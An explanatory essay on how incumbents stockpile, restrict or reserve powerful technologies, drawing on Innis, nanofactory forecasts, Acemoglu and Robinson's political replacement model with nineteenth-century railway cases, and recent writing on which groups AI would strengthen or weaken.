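# How those in power may stockpile, restrict or reserve powerful automation, and how far this slows a shift in power

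## What are stockpiling, access restriction and caste systems of access?

Stockpiling, access restriction and caste systems of access are three ways people in power can try to keep a new technology from weakening them. All three leave other people without the technology, or with a poorer version of it. Most of the known cases come from economic history, but there is also a more speculative literature on machines that could make most goods, or do most jobs, with very little human work.

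An incumbent is a person, firm, profession, class or state that holds an advantage under present arrangements, such as a factory owner or a medical association that decides who may prescribe drugs. A shift in power is a lasting change in who can make binding decisions or command resources. It occurs when a landed class loses control of parliament to manufacturers, but not when a firm merely loses a large contract. Automation can cause such a shift because many advantages rest on owning something that other people need. A mill owner, for example, has power over people who need cloth or wages. The same invention can weaken the owner, if it is cheap enough for every household to make its own cloth, or strengthen the owner, if it lets the mill run without workers.

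The three strategies differ in what the incumbent controls. In stockpiling, the incumbent controls the stock, either by acquiring more of a technology, its inputs or the rights to it than it needs, or by holding the technology unreleased, so that rivals go without. In access restriction, the incumbent controls permission through rules or practices that determine who may own, use or learn a technology, even though the machines themselves may be plentiful. A driving licence, for example, restricts the use of cars, but most adults can earn one. A caste system of access is a severe form of access restriction, because permission depends on a rank that people inherit or find almost impossible to change. Whoever controls the rank therefore controls access, and people excluded by rank can do little or nothing to gain it.

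### A town with a cheap loom

Suppose six families own all the mills in a river town. They employ 400 people, sell all the cloth, and fill most of the council seats, because most voters work for them or rent from them. A mechanic arrives with a table-sized weaving machine that costs £10 to build. Anyone can learn to use it in an afternoon, and it makes enough cloth for a household, with some left over to sell. If the machine spreads, the families will lose their customers and workers, and probably control of the council a few elections later.

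The families might begin by paying the mechanic £50 for every machine he has and locking them all in a shed. Nobody else in town can then get a loom, whether they are a rich newcomer or a mill hand. But the mechanic clears £40 on each sale, so he has every reason to build more. At ten machines a week, the families spend £26,000 a year on looms they do not want, and other mechanics soon hear about the price. It would be cheaper to buy something the mechanic cannot make more of, such as his patent or the whole output of the one foundry that casts the loom's steel comb. That works until the patent expires or a second foundry learns to cast the comb. A family that invented the loom in its own workshop and told nobody would also be stockpiling. Its main expense would be secrecy, which includes paying the workmen enough that none of them leaves and talks.

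Alternatively, the council passes a bye-law that bans weaving by machine without a licence, and it grants licences only to people who have served seven years in a mill. Every shop can now sell looms. The bye-law excludes nearly the whole town at first, though a patient mill hand can eventually get a licence. The families no longer have to buy machines, but they have to pay for inspectors and prosecutions and keep their majority on the council. Enforcement costs more as the number of looms grows, because any cellar might hide one. The bye-law also applies only within the town, so the next town can still weave cheaply and send its cloth down the river.

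The council could go further and reserve licences for families that owned a mill in the year of the bye-law, and for their descendants. Mill hands and their children could then no longer earn a licence through skill and patience. The families would have to keep a register of descent, rule on marriages and adoptions, and turn away good weavers whose work might have made them money. The rule would be easy to police, since everybody in a small town knows who belongs to a mill family. The larger drawback is probably political. Under the seven-year rule, an ambitious apprentice who smuggles a loom risks losing the licence at the end. The hereditary rule removes that prospect, so the apprentice may as well smuggle, leave or organise.

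Real cases often mix these forms. An incumbent can buy and hoard patents, but a patent is valuable only because a court will forbid other people to use the invention. A licence fee of £1,000 is formally an ordinary restriction, but it works much like a caste rule if only the mill families have £1,000 and they leave it to their children. It is therefore safer to judge a system by who gets access over a generation or two than by the wording of its rules.

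### Refusing a technology and capturing it

The mill families may keep the loom from others whether or not they want it themselves. They may refuse it altogether, even in their own mills, so that the 400 hands keep their jobs and the town goes on paying the old price for cloth. Or they may capture it by installing looms in their own mills, dismissing 300 of the hands, and using the same patent and bye-law to keep looms out of the cottages.

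Refusal and capture look identical to a household without a loom, but they affect power very differently. Refusal preserves the old balance, including the ability of 400 workers to stop the mills by staying at home. Capture removes most of that ability and leaves the families stronger than they were before the mechanic arrived. A restriction is therefore weak evidence that anyone is holding a technology back, because the incumbent may be adopting it as fast as possible and denying it only to others.

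Incumbents have good reason to want a powerful machine largely when they can keep it to themselves, and may otherwise prefer that nobody has it. Rulers may block even a change that would enrich their country if it makes them more likely to lose power. Economists call this the political replacement effect.

### Monopolies of knowledge

Writers in different fields seem to have arrived separately at the worry that incumbents will hoard a powerful technology or restrict access to it. The oldest version described here concerns writing as a technology.

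The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis held that each medium of communication allows some group to build up a "monopoly of knowledge", which lasts until force or a new medium breaks it. In *Minerva's Owl*, Innis (1947) argued that where writing is hard to learn, it ends up in the hands of "a special class", and this helps to keep aristocracies in place. Writing cuneiform on clay took long training, so few people learned it, and the temples whose priests had the skill became the centres of cities. The difficulty of the script kept farmers from writing without any ruler having to forbid it, so a definition of access restriction has to cover practices as well as rules.

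Innis (1951), in *The Bias of Communication*, argued that such monopolies fail at their fringes. In his account, Semitic peoples in contact with Egypt borrowed the simplest Egyptian signs, dropped the complicated ones and so produced an alphabet, which the Phoenicians reduced to twenty-two consonants to suit their sea trade. Much later, guilds of copyists controlled book production in Europe's large cities, and the high price of large books gave people a reason to look for a mechanical method. Printing appeared in Germany, at the margin of the copyists' territory, where many small jurisdictions made control easier to evade than in centralised France, where Paris had no press until 1469.

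Some of Innis's cases fit the other strategies. The kings of Pergamum were building a library to rival the one at Alexandria when export bans cut off their supply of papyrus. They turned to parchment on a large scale, and it later displaced papyrus for scripture and law. Withholding an input had encouraged a substitute that was better for some purposes. Innis's closest example to a caste system of access is a monopoly of the Brahmins in India, which he said rested on oral tradition. He argued that Buddhism spread partly because it emphasised writing and appealed to the lower classes.

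Innis covers several thousand years in a few dozen pages and picks cases that suit the pattern. He partly concedes this in the preface to the 1951 book, where he writes that he may have extended the theory of monopoly "to undue limits". The monopolies he describes also tend to grow out of the medium itself, with little sign that anyone planned them, so his work is more useful for understanding where restrictions fail than what incumbents intend.

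### The nanofactory writers

In the 2000s a small group of technologists and futurists came to a similar worry by thinking about the nanofactory, a hypothetical desktop machine that would build goods molecule by molecule from a cheap feedstock such as acetylene or propane. It could also build the parts of another nanofactory. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy and research group, told Cascio (2006) in the interview *Revolution in a Box* that someone starting with one machine could have thousands within a day.

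In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) estimated how such a machine would affect prices. He assumed a household model that sells for $4,400, makes a kilogram of goods an hour, and runs half the time for ten years. It would make about 44,000 kg of goods in its life, so its purchase price would add only ten cents to the cost of each kilogram. He added at least twenty cents a kilogram for licence fees, taxes, insurance, safety inspections, payments for designs and similar charges. Even if materials and energy were free, goods would therefore cost at least thirty cents a kilogram, and two thirds of that minimum would come from charges that people impose on the machine.

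Freitas wrote that a proper forecast would have to include the responses of "existing power centers" such as companies, wealthy investors, influential politicians and activists, who would probably oppose or at least delay the dilution of their influence. He thought it unlikely that anyone would sell a nanofactory able to copy itself, because one sale would eliminate all later sales and threaten every other manufacturer's products. He compared this to farming, where crops reproduce themselves but large seed companies survive in part by selling new seed every season. Governments would also have a reason to keep self-copying nanofactories off the market, since they would not want citizens making contraband.

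The argument is framed as resistance to nanofactories, but the figures suggest that companies would try to control them for profit. If one nanofactory could build another for about $10, as he supposed, a manufacturer charging $4,400 would take in 440 times the production cost, though sales, legal and insurance expenses would absorb part of the difference. Such a company would be eager to sell the machine, provided that it came with a lock restricting its use.

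In *Corporate Cornucopia*, Michael Vassar (2006) asked what a rational, profit-seeking company would do if it built the first nanofactory and had a few years before others caught up. The company would first keep the machine secret. It would keep spending borrowed money on research it had already finished, so that the machine looked ruinously expensive to develop, while selling modest products such as diamonds and nanotubes. The research programme would also employ a large share of the world's experts, which would keep them from working for competitors. Broad patents might delay rivals by a few months even if courts later struck them down. Once the machine was public, the company could sell cheaper versions in poorer regions, with location sensors that disabled them anywhere else, and use biometric sensors to set the price according to who the buyer was.

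The secrecy and the hiring are forms of stockpiling, and the sensors restrict access without an inspector. Vassar did not propose hereditary rank, but a product that can identify its buyer and charge accordingly could enforce rank as easily as price. Established interests play a smaller part in his account than in Freitas's, and the newcomer wins and becomes the incumbent. Some countries might refuse imports and some governments might try to seize the technology, but he thought a general boycott extremely unlikely, and the company could sell fuel into the world oil market, where a boycott would hardly affect it.

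He wanted the technique kept secret or in very trustworthy hands both for profit and because nanofactories could feed arms races and make enough computing power to bring about uncontrolled AI. Most of the measures in his essay that protect the public also protect the profit, so an outsider could not easily tell from the measures alone which purpose they served.

Two others in the same circle discussed how access might be controlled. In *From The Enlightenment to N-Lightenment*, Buerger (2006), a criminologist and former police officer, thought that the dominant economic forces would keep control through raw materials and, above all, through patents and copyright. He could imagine governments handing out machines of limited capacity to the poor as welfare, partly to keep them quiet. In *The (Needed) New Economics of Abundance*, Burgess (2006) wanted broad and inexpensive licensing settled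 early, before entrenched interests could fix the rules in their own favour.

Treder and Phoenix told Cascio that a government could easily make unrestricted manufacturing a crime but would find it far harder to prevent. Prevention would mean allowing no private nanofactories anywhere in the world, which they considered probably impossible and certainly oppressive. *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, a Nanotechnology Now press kit, describes how overly tight restrictions might lead to a black market supplying both ordinary citizens and criminals, and then to more repression by the authorities.

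These are forecasts about a hypothetical machine, mostly by people who hoped to see it built, so they are not evidence of how incumbents behave. They are useful for their detailed treatment of an owner's options.

Essays on labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do a job without a human worker, later applied the theme to a technology that companies are already building. An incumbent might hoard or ration compute, which is the chips and computer time needed to train and run AI models, or access to frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute among the main drivers of recent progress. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The best of these trailed the best closed models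 by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a British government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer cannot take back weights once they are published, but anyone who copies them still needs compute to run the model.

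## Why would people in power turn down a technology that makes their country richer?

A ruler who takes a fifth of everything a country produces gains when it produces more. If railways raise output from 100 to 120, tax revenue rises from 20 to 24 at the same tax rate. Yet several European governments held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. The best-known explanation among economists is that growth can change who collects the tax. This explanation builds on an older argument about firms, which is easier to follow because only profit is at stake.

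### The replacement effect in firms

In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist or an outsider has more to gain from a cheaper way of making the same product. Suppose one firm makes all the rope in a country and earns £100,000 a year, and a new machine would raise the profit from that market to £130,000. An outsider who invents the machine and takes the market gains £130,000. The incumbent gains only £30,000, because it already earns £100,000. If the machine costs the equivalent of £50,000 a year to develop, only the outsider will develop it. An incumbent gains less than a newcomer from an innovation because the innovation replaces profits the incumbent already has, which is known as the replacement effect.

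The outsider earns the full £130,000 only if the machine is so cheap to run that competition from rope made the old way no longer limits what the outsider can charge. If the improvement is smaller, the outsider gains less, but Arrow showed that it still gains more than the monopolist would.

Arrow assumed that no rival could enter the monopolist's market. But a rope-maker who expects somebody else to get the machine has £100,000 of existing profit to protect, and may want the machine badly, even if only to keep it from being used. Arrow's result is also about cheaper ways to make an existing product, and it can reverse for new products. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a firm that would sell both the old product and the new one can gain more than a newcomer who must compete with the old one, if the new product is better.

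A ruler who taxes everyone has little reason to care which firm makes rope, because a newcomer with a better machine earns larger profits that are just as taxable as the old firm's. If the ruler turns the machine away, it probably threatens something the ruler cannot recover through taxes.

### A ruler whom citizens can remove

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that people in power may turn down such a technology because they fear losing political power. The steps below follow their fuller model of this "political replacement effect" in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006).

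A country produces output A. A new technology would raise output to αA, where α is greater than 1, and costs nothing to adopt. "Technology" here includes legal reforms that make people more productive, such as secure property rights. The ruler taxes a fixed share of output, the highest share citizens will pay before they hide their work from the tax collector. A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on.

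In each period the ruler first decides whether to adopt the technology. The citizens then see the cost of removing the ruler, which is random, and decide whether to remove the ruler. The cost is a fraction z of output if the ruler has refused the technology and z′ if the ruler has adopted it. Either can be negative, since a country may gain by getting rid of an incompetent ruler. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because that decision comes after the period's contest for office is over.

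The citizens choose whichever ruler leaves them better off. If the ruler has adopted the technology, they get αA by keeping the ruler and (α − z′)A by choosing a new one, so they remove the ruler only when z′ is below zero. If the ruler has refused the technology, they get A by keeping the ruler and (α − z)A by choosing a new one, so they remove the ruler whenever z is below α − 1. If the technology adds 20 per cent to output, they will therefore give up as much as 20 per cent of output to remove a ruler who blocks it.

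So far no ruler has any reason to block. Refusal brings in less tax and makes the citizens angrier. The argument needs one more assumption, that adoption makes a ruler cheaper to remove, and Acemoglu and Robinson offer three reasons to believe it:

- The technology may enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who can spend the money on a bid for power.
- It may move unrest to new places. A ruler with 1,000 soldiers who knows that two provinces out of ten are rebellious can post 500 in each. If new industry could cause a rising in any of the ten, each province gets 100.
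- A ruler who has lasted is probably good at managing the society as it is, and may be worse at managing a different one.

In the model, z′ is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½, and z anywhere between γμ − ½ and γμ + ½. Here μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much the technology reduces that entrenchment. A γ of 1 means no reduction, and a γ of 3 means a reduction of two thirds.

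The ruler's chance of surviving follows from the citizens' rule. After adoption, the ruler survives if z′ is zero or more, which has a probability of ½ + μ. After refusal, the ruler survives if z is at least α − 1, which has a probability of ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Neither figure can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Because all future tax revenue grows in proportion to output, office is worth α times as much with the technology as without it. The ruler therefore adopts when

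α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

### Three rulers with the same choice

Suppose the technology raises output by 20 per cent (α = 1.2) and reduces any ruler's entrenchment by two thirds (γ = 3). The table applies the formula to three rulers. The value columns show the chance of survival multiplied by the worth of office, which is set at 1 without the technology.

| Ruler | μ | Chance of removal if the ruler adopts | Chance of removal if the ruler refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
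|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under strong competition | 0.05 | 45% | 55% | 0.66 | 0.45 | Adopts |
| Half-secure | 0.20 | 30% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| Very secure | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The first ruler has almost no entrenchment to lose, so the greater danger is angering citizens by refusing the technology. The third could lose a lot of entrenchment and still be safe. Adopting the technology triples the half-secure ruler's risk of removal, from 10 to 30 per cent, and an extra fifth of revenue does not make up for it.

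With these numbers, a ruler gains by blocking the technology if μ lies between about 0.17 and 0.33. At the upper end, the ruler would face no chance of removal after refusing the technology and a 17 per cent chance after adopting it. A ruler can therefore be "very secure" in this sense and still risk removal for the sake of growth.

The size of the gain also affects the decision. The half-secure ruler who blocks a 20 per cent improvement would accept one of 25 per cent if it were no more disruptive. But larger improvements probably are more disruptive, and the formula doesn't show whether the extra gain would outweigh the extra disruption. In the model, blocking slows progress but doesn't stop it. The half-secure ruler faces a 10 per cent chance of removal in each period, and every successor adopts the new technology on taking office, so the country still advances about once in ten periods.

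The finding about weak rulers is less robust than the finding about secure ones, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the technology reduces a ruler's entrenchment proportionally, so a ruler with little entrenchment loses little. If the technology instead reduced every ruler's security by 0.40, as it does for the half-secure ruler in the table, the ruler under strong competition would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving by refusing it and a 55 per cent chance by adopting it, and so would also block it. Competition makes rulers welcome new technology only if the technology does not weaken them much more than the citizens' anger would.

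### Rents from office and threats from abroad

Rulers may receive income from office that does not grow with technology, such as dues from serfs or a share of a mine. Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed rent like this to their model. It makes blocking more likely, because a ruler who loses office loses the rent, and adopting the technology does not increase it. Suppose a ruler is slightly weaker than the half-secure one, with μ at 0.15, and values next period's income at nine tenths of this period's. This ruler adopts by a narrow margin if there is no rent, but blocks if the rent exceeds about two fifths of tax revenue.

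Rulers may also eventually stop blocking technology because the rent is fixed. As successive newcomers raise output, tax revenue grows relative to the rent, until even an entrenched ruler prefers growth. A better educated workforce makes this happen sooner because it gets more out of the technology. However, rulers may see the danger and neglect schools for the same reason that they refuse railways.

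A foreign enemy gives rulers a reason to adopt the technology. Suppose the half-secure ruler in the table has a neighbour who will invade with a probability of 20 per cent if the country stays backward and 4 per cent if it adopts. The ruler's chance of surviving both the citizens and the invader is now 67 per cent with the technology and 72 per cent without it. Adoption is still slightly riskier, but the extra revenue now outweighs the added risk, so the ruler who blocked the technology in peacetime adopts it.

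### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

Blocking the technology leaves the half-secure ruler's country a sixth poorer than it could be. That loss seems large enough for both sides to gain from a deal in which the ruler lets the technology in and the citizens promise a generous pension if the ruler later falls. The Coase theorem, a standard result in economics, holds that people will find such deals if property rights are clear and nothing obstructs bargaining, whoever owns what at the start.

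Acemoglu (2003), in *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, explains why the reasoning fails for rulers. Contracts depend on courts to enforce them, and the state controls the courts. Rulers who stay in power cannot bind themselves, so they might accept a payment and go on blocking the technology, or allow the factories and then seize them. If they give up power, the citizens cannot bind themselves either. A deposed ruler has no army or votes with which to enforce a promised pension, and the new government has other uses for the money. The commitment problem is that winners cannot credibly promise to compensate losers once the losers have given up their power.

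Acemoglu notes that rulers and citizens deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of future punishment can make some promises credible, and a constitution can help. An upper house in which the old elite keeps a veto probably reassures them more than a pension would, because its members can defend the house themselves.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the mechanism. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them first required redistributing political power among the players. But the players risked far less than rulers do, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often an inability to commit has held back real countries.

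### Russia, Austria-Hungary and their neighbours

Acemoglu and Robinson look to nineteenth-century Europe, particularly its railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany had 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km, and the far larger Russian Empire had 501 km.

Tsar Nicholas I of Russia (1825–55) came to the throne during an attempted coup by army officers, the Decembrists. According to historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson, his government deliberately held industry back. It feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let them move about, and that schools would breed opposition to the monarchy. After Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56, the next tsar, Alexander II, concluded that backwardness left the country open to attack. He freed the serfs, brought in a Western legal system and began a large programme of railway building.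 Industry and the urban working class grew quickly, and in 1905 there was a revolution, much as Nicholas's officials had feared.

The Austrian evidence is more explicit. Emperor Francis I refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", in the words of the historian Jerome Blum. After the French Revolution, his officials came to see industrial workers as carriers of revolutionary ideas, so they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. Francis died in 1835, but his minister Metternich continued much the same policy until the revolutions of 1848. Afterwards the government freed the peasants and began to promote industry with some vigour.

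In both empires, landowners drew large rents from serfdom or something close to it, and a new regime could easily have seized their land. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore see these landowners as rulers who were only partly secure in power and had a great deal to lose.

Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain's landed aristocracy at the secure end. It gave up power slowly, through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the House of Lords protected its interests until after 1906. Many aristocrats also had money in trade, and feudal labour had long disappeared. They explain the German case by an alliance between the Junkers, the landowning nobles of Prussia, and the new industrialists. The Junkers kept enough political power to win tariffs on imported grain from the 1870s, so they could make industrial Germany pay them for some of their losses. Acemoglu and Robinson place the nineteenth-century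 United States at the competitive end, where voters and the constitution kept politicians weak.

Japan's rulers, who had severely restricted foreign trade, changed course after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. They then industrialised while keeping power close to the centre. The government stripped the great lords of their power and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to it. It captured the new technology instead of refusing it, and avoided the political replacement effect by limiting who could gain power from the profits.

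### How well the cases fit

There is good evidence that fear of revolution was the motive, since officials gave it as their reason and several historians working independently found it in the record. Acemoglu and Robinson are more cautious about the comparison between countries, and call their readings "necessarily speculative". They had no measure of how secure each ruler was, so they inferred it partly from how the ruler behaved. A reader who knew only that the tsar appointed every minister and answered to no parliament might well have judged him very secure, and so predicted that he would allow railways.

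Germany is hard to explain by its elite's fear of losing power. By 1850 it had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg Empire, but the alliance that is supposed to have made its elite secure formed only after 1848. Before then, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Prussian authorities distrusted railways and the Junkers opposed factories in the east. In the 2002 draft of *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, they also remark that Germany went through the revolutions of 1848 as intensely as Austria-Hungary did. If the German elite felt as threatened as the Austrian one, it should have blocked railways and factories as firmly.

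The contrast with Britain is weaker evidence than it looks that an elite will accept economic losses if its power is safe. Acemoglu and Robinson report that land rents and prices in Britain rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s. So when landowners could still have stopped industry, they were not yet losing money from it.

Russian policy was also a little less rigid than Acemoglu and Robinson's account suggests. Under Nicholas, a short railway from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and the state finished a long one to Moscow in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson write that the country built only one line during his reign.

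Blocking may have delayed Russia's industrialisation by decades, but something else was also holding the country back. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce estimates of industrial output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1860 Russia stood at 8, among the other poor countries of the period, a little below Italy and Spain and just above Japan. By 1913, after half a century in which the government mostly favoured industry, Russia had reached 20 and Germany 85.

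The economic historian Peer Vries makes a similar but broader complaint in *Does wealth entirely depend on inclusive institutions and pluralist politics?* (2012), a review of *Why Nations Fail*, in which Acemoglu and Robinson extended their argument to much of world history. He objects that they pass over the direct causes of growth, such as land, labour, capital and trade, and rely on dated scholarship about China, the Ottoman Empire and Latin America.

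Vries points to an alternative explanation from the economist Jeffrey Williamson, who attributed the poverty of what became the Third World largely to trade. Countries rich in natural resources did best in the short run by exporting them. The people who owned the resources collected high rents and saw no need for factories, which would have been hard to run at a profit anyway. A Russian landowner who sold grain abroad might have ignored industry for the same reason, without fearing it. But indifference cannot explain why an emperor would reject a railway that others had offered to build. Vries also accepts that politics was crucial in countries such as Canada and the United States, which industrialised despite their plentiful resources.

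### Do economic losers do the blocking?

Others argue that people block technology mainly to protect their incomes. Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that stable countries gradually fill up with organised groups that defend their share at everyone else's expense. The economic historian Joel Mokyr described in 1990 how skilled artisans fought new machines. In a 1996 model by Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, people who have invested in an old technology use politics to keep out the new one. Later in the 1990s, Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott modelled groups that have a monopoly over existing ways of working and make it costly for anyone with a better method to enter the industry.

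The first of Acemoglu and Robinson's two replies is that economic losers have seldom stopped a major change. The most famous example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and failed. This shows that such groups rarely win outright, but they may still cause long delays. How much delay lobbying causes is a statistical question, so it can't be settled by listing famous defeats.

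The second reply is that a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to tax it. If the group is sure of keeping its power, it would do better to allow the technology and tax the gains. On this view, losing money gives people a reason to block a technology only if they also expect to lose power.

The reply is persuasive for an absolute monarch, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's own model it has limits even for a secure one. They imagine a monopolist who runs the government and faces a rival with a better technology. The monopolist can block the rival, or give up the business and tax the rival's sales. Taxing brings in more than trading only if the rival's productivity advantage is larger than the monopolist's mark-up, the ratio of its price to its cost. If the monopolist charges twice its cost, the rival must be more than twice as productive. A rival who was 20 per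 cent more productive would yield 40 per cent less in tax than the monopolist earns in profit. The monopolist would block that rival if blocking cost little, even with no fear of losing office. The result depends on the kind of tax available, because a tax on sales also reduces sales.

Many groups can block a technology but have no way to tax the gains from it. A medical association may decide who can prescribe a drug, but it cannot charge every pharmacist who would otherwise sell it. A guild can expel a member for using a machine, but it has no claim on the profits of a factory outside the town. Because such groups cannot let the technology in and take a share of the proceeds, they may block it purely to protect their incomes, even in a country whose rulers would welcome it.

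## Does AI threaten those in power or strengthen them?

People in power have a reason to hold AI back only if it would weaken them. The emperors who refused railways feared that railways would lead to their overthrow. Most people who hold power today have less to fear from AI, because it seems likely to do the work of the employees, officials and soldiers they now depend on. AI mainly threatens people whose position depends on doing that work.

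Software with a tax lawyer's knowledge would destroy the lawyer's advantage, because clients need the lawyer for knowledge that few people have. A landlord would keep their advantage, since tenants would still need the building and no program can make more land in the middle of a city. Most incumbents have both kinds of advantage, so they can expect to gain in some ways and lose in others. The table assumes AI that can replace most human workers.

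| Group | What it would lose | What it would gain | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | The value of assets that AI makes obsolete; perhaps secure title, if a government or a stronger rival seizes property | Labour that money can buy in any quantity; higher returns on land, energy and compute | Capture |
| Established firms | The head start that a large, trained staff gives; profits, if AI suppliers raise their prices | Lower wage bills and faster expansion | Capture, with resistance to powerful AI suppliers |
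| Skilled professions | The scarcity of their skill; junior posts | More output for senior members | Both: resistance to use by outsiders, capture for their own use |
| Governments | Income tax from wages; independence from AI companies | Surveillance, cheaper administration, and forces that do not refuse orders | Capture, with restrictions on others |
| Countries without frontier AI | Tax revenue and bargaining power abroad | Cheap expertise, for as long as the supplier sells it | Both: adoption, with resistance to dependence |

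### Owners and established firms

Talent is hard to buy at present. An investor who wants a new drug has to work out which chemists are good and persuade them to leave work they may care about more than their salary. If a program were as good as the best chemist, anyone who could pay for the compute could run a thousand copies. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, expect landlords and energy companies to make more money than ever in such an economy. A café chain would do badly, because its customers live on wages. Owners as a class should therefore favour automation, although many of them will own businesses that lose from it.

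Drago and Laine describe how automation might move through a large office-based company. They imagine a system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring juniors, then dismisses those it has, and later does the same with their managers. Eventually a few boards may find that the chief executive is slower than the software, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. The owners gain throughout, but the executives who began the process may eventually lose out.

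AI can lower a company's wage bill but leave the company less secure. A newcomer would need decades to match an accountancy firm with 5,000 trained staff, unless it could rent AI that does the same work by the hour. The firm is also vulnerable to its AI suppliers. Once it has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around AI, the leading AI companies could raise their prices and take much of the gain, as Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Carvalho considers accounting, customer support, marketing and consulting among the most exposed industries. Such firms have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly and to lobby against the market power of the companies that sell it.

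### Skilled professions

Carvalho compares people who lose their position to a machine with the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, who were skilled with the sword but lost to conscripted peasants with rifles. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual work, and displaced workers could move into jobs that needed more thought. AI replaces the thinking, so a displaced lawyer or radiologist may have no better job to move into.

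The loss would probably fall unevenly within each profession. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms may use AI to close the entry routes into skilled work, while the gains go to owners, technology platforms and a small layer of established experts. A senior partner who once supervised twenty juniors might supervise twenty programs and keep the juniors' salaries. That partner would want AI to be available to the firm but not to the public, which a licensing rule can achieve. A professional body that calls for caution about AI may therefore be defending its members' exclusive right to use it.

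The optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expect most workers to keep their jobs and learn to do them with AI, as workers adapted to earlier machines. If the optimists are right, the professions have little reason to resist AI.

### Governments, with and without frontier AI

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that a new technology never strengthens a ruler's hold on power, but AI could do so. A government depends on its police and army, who can overthrow it or refuse to fire on a crowd. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that automated forces and surveillance would remove much of this check on the government. A ruler who adopted AI would then collect more revenue and face less danger, and no ruler in the model would have a reason to refuse it.

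That conclusion depends on the ruler controlling the system. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as unemployed people need more support, so governments would have to agree with AI companies on what to tax, and the companies would gain a say in how the money is spent. Suppliers may also attach conditions to the use of their systems. In January 2026, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic to drop its usage policy and make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and weapons with no human in control, and the Pentagon refused.

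Carvalho argues that Western governments will press ahead anyway because of rivalry with China and debt. The rivalry works like the threat of invasion in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The US Treasury puts the federal government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion, nearly all of it for pensions and health care, and politicians see no way to pay for these without a new source of growth.

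Countries without frontier AI have a harder choice. Carvalho reports that between 2013 and 2023 private investors put $335 billion into AI in the United States, $104 billion in China and $22 billion in Britain, which came third. A country that rents its intellectual labour from abroad can lose it suddenly if the supplier or its government cuts off access. The country may also struggle to tax the supplier, which can charge its local branch large fees for software held in a tax haven and so report little profit in the country where its customers are. Poorer countries might have only minerals to bargain with.

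An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, calls the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "algorithmic colonialism". But refusing AI altogether would leave a country in the global south poorer and no better defended, so it is more likely to buy the technology while trying to build its own.

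### The argument that AI would freeze the social order

Rudolf Laine's 2024 essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, later a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, goes further and claims that AI could make today's inequalities permanent. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at almost all mental work. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

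Once AI does all the work, including that of founders, social mobility would be "extinct", in the words of the essay that Alexander quotes. People without money can now rise by working, especially by founding a business, but that route would close. Everybody would also have equally good AI investment advice, so all capital would grow at about the same rate. Someone who enters this period with £1 million and someone who enters with £10,000 might both become a thousand times richer, but the first would still have a hundred times as much as the second, and the same gap would separate their heirs.

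In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also explain why the powerful would stop looking after everyone else. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because the investment earns a return and because those people can threaten their hold on power. Even a selfish government would spend £5 on schooling that later brings in £8 of tax on wages. If AI cut wages to a ninth of their former level, the same schooling would bring in less than £1, and the government would have to be generous to keep funding it. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that the problem is who would pay them.

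People who start with nothing and succeed are among the main threats to any established elite, so an elite that no longer needs to hire or educate them becomes harder to replace.

### What oil states show

Some governments, called rentier states, already draw much of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Many of these states have poor and neglected populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine take the name and the logic of the "intelligence curse" from it.

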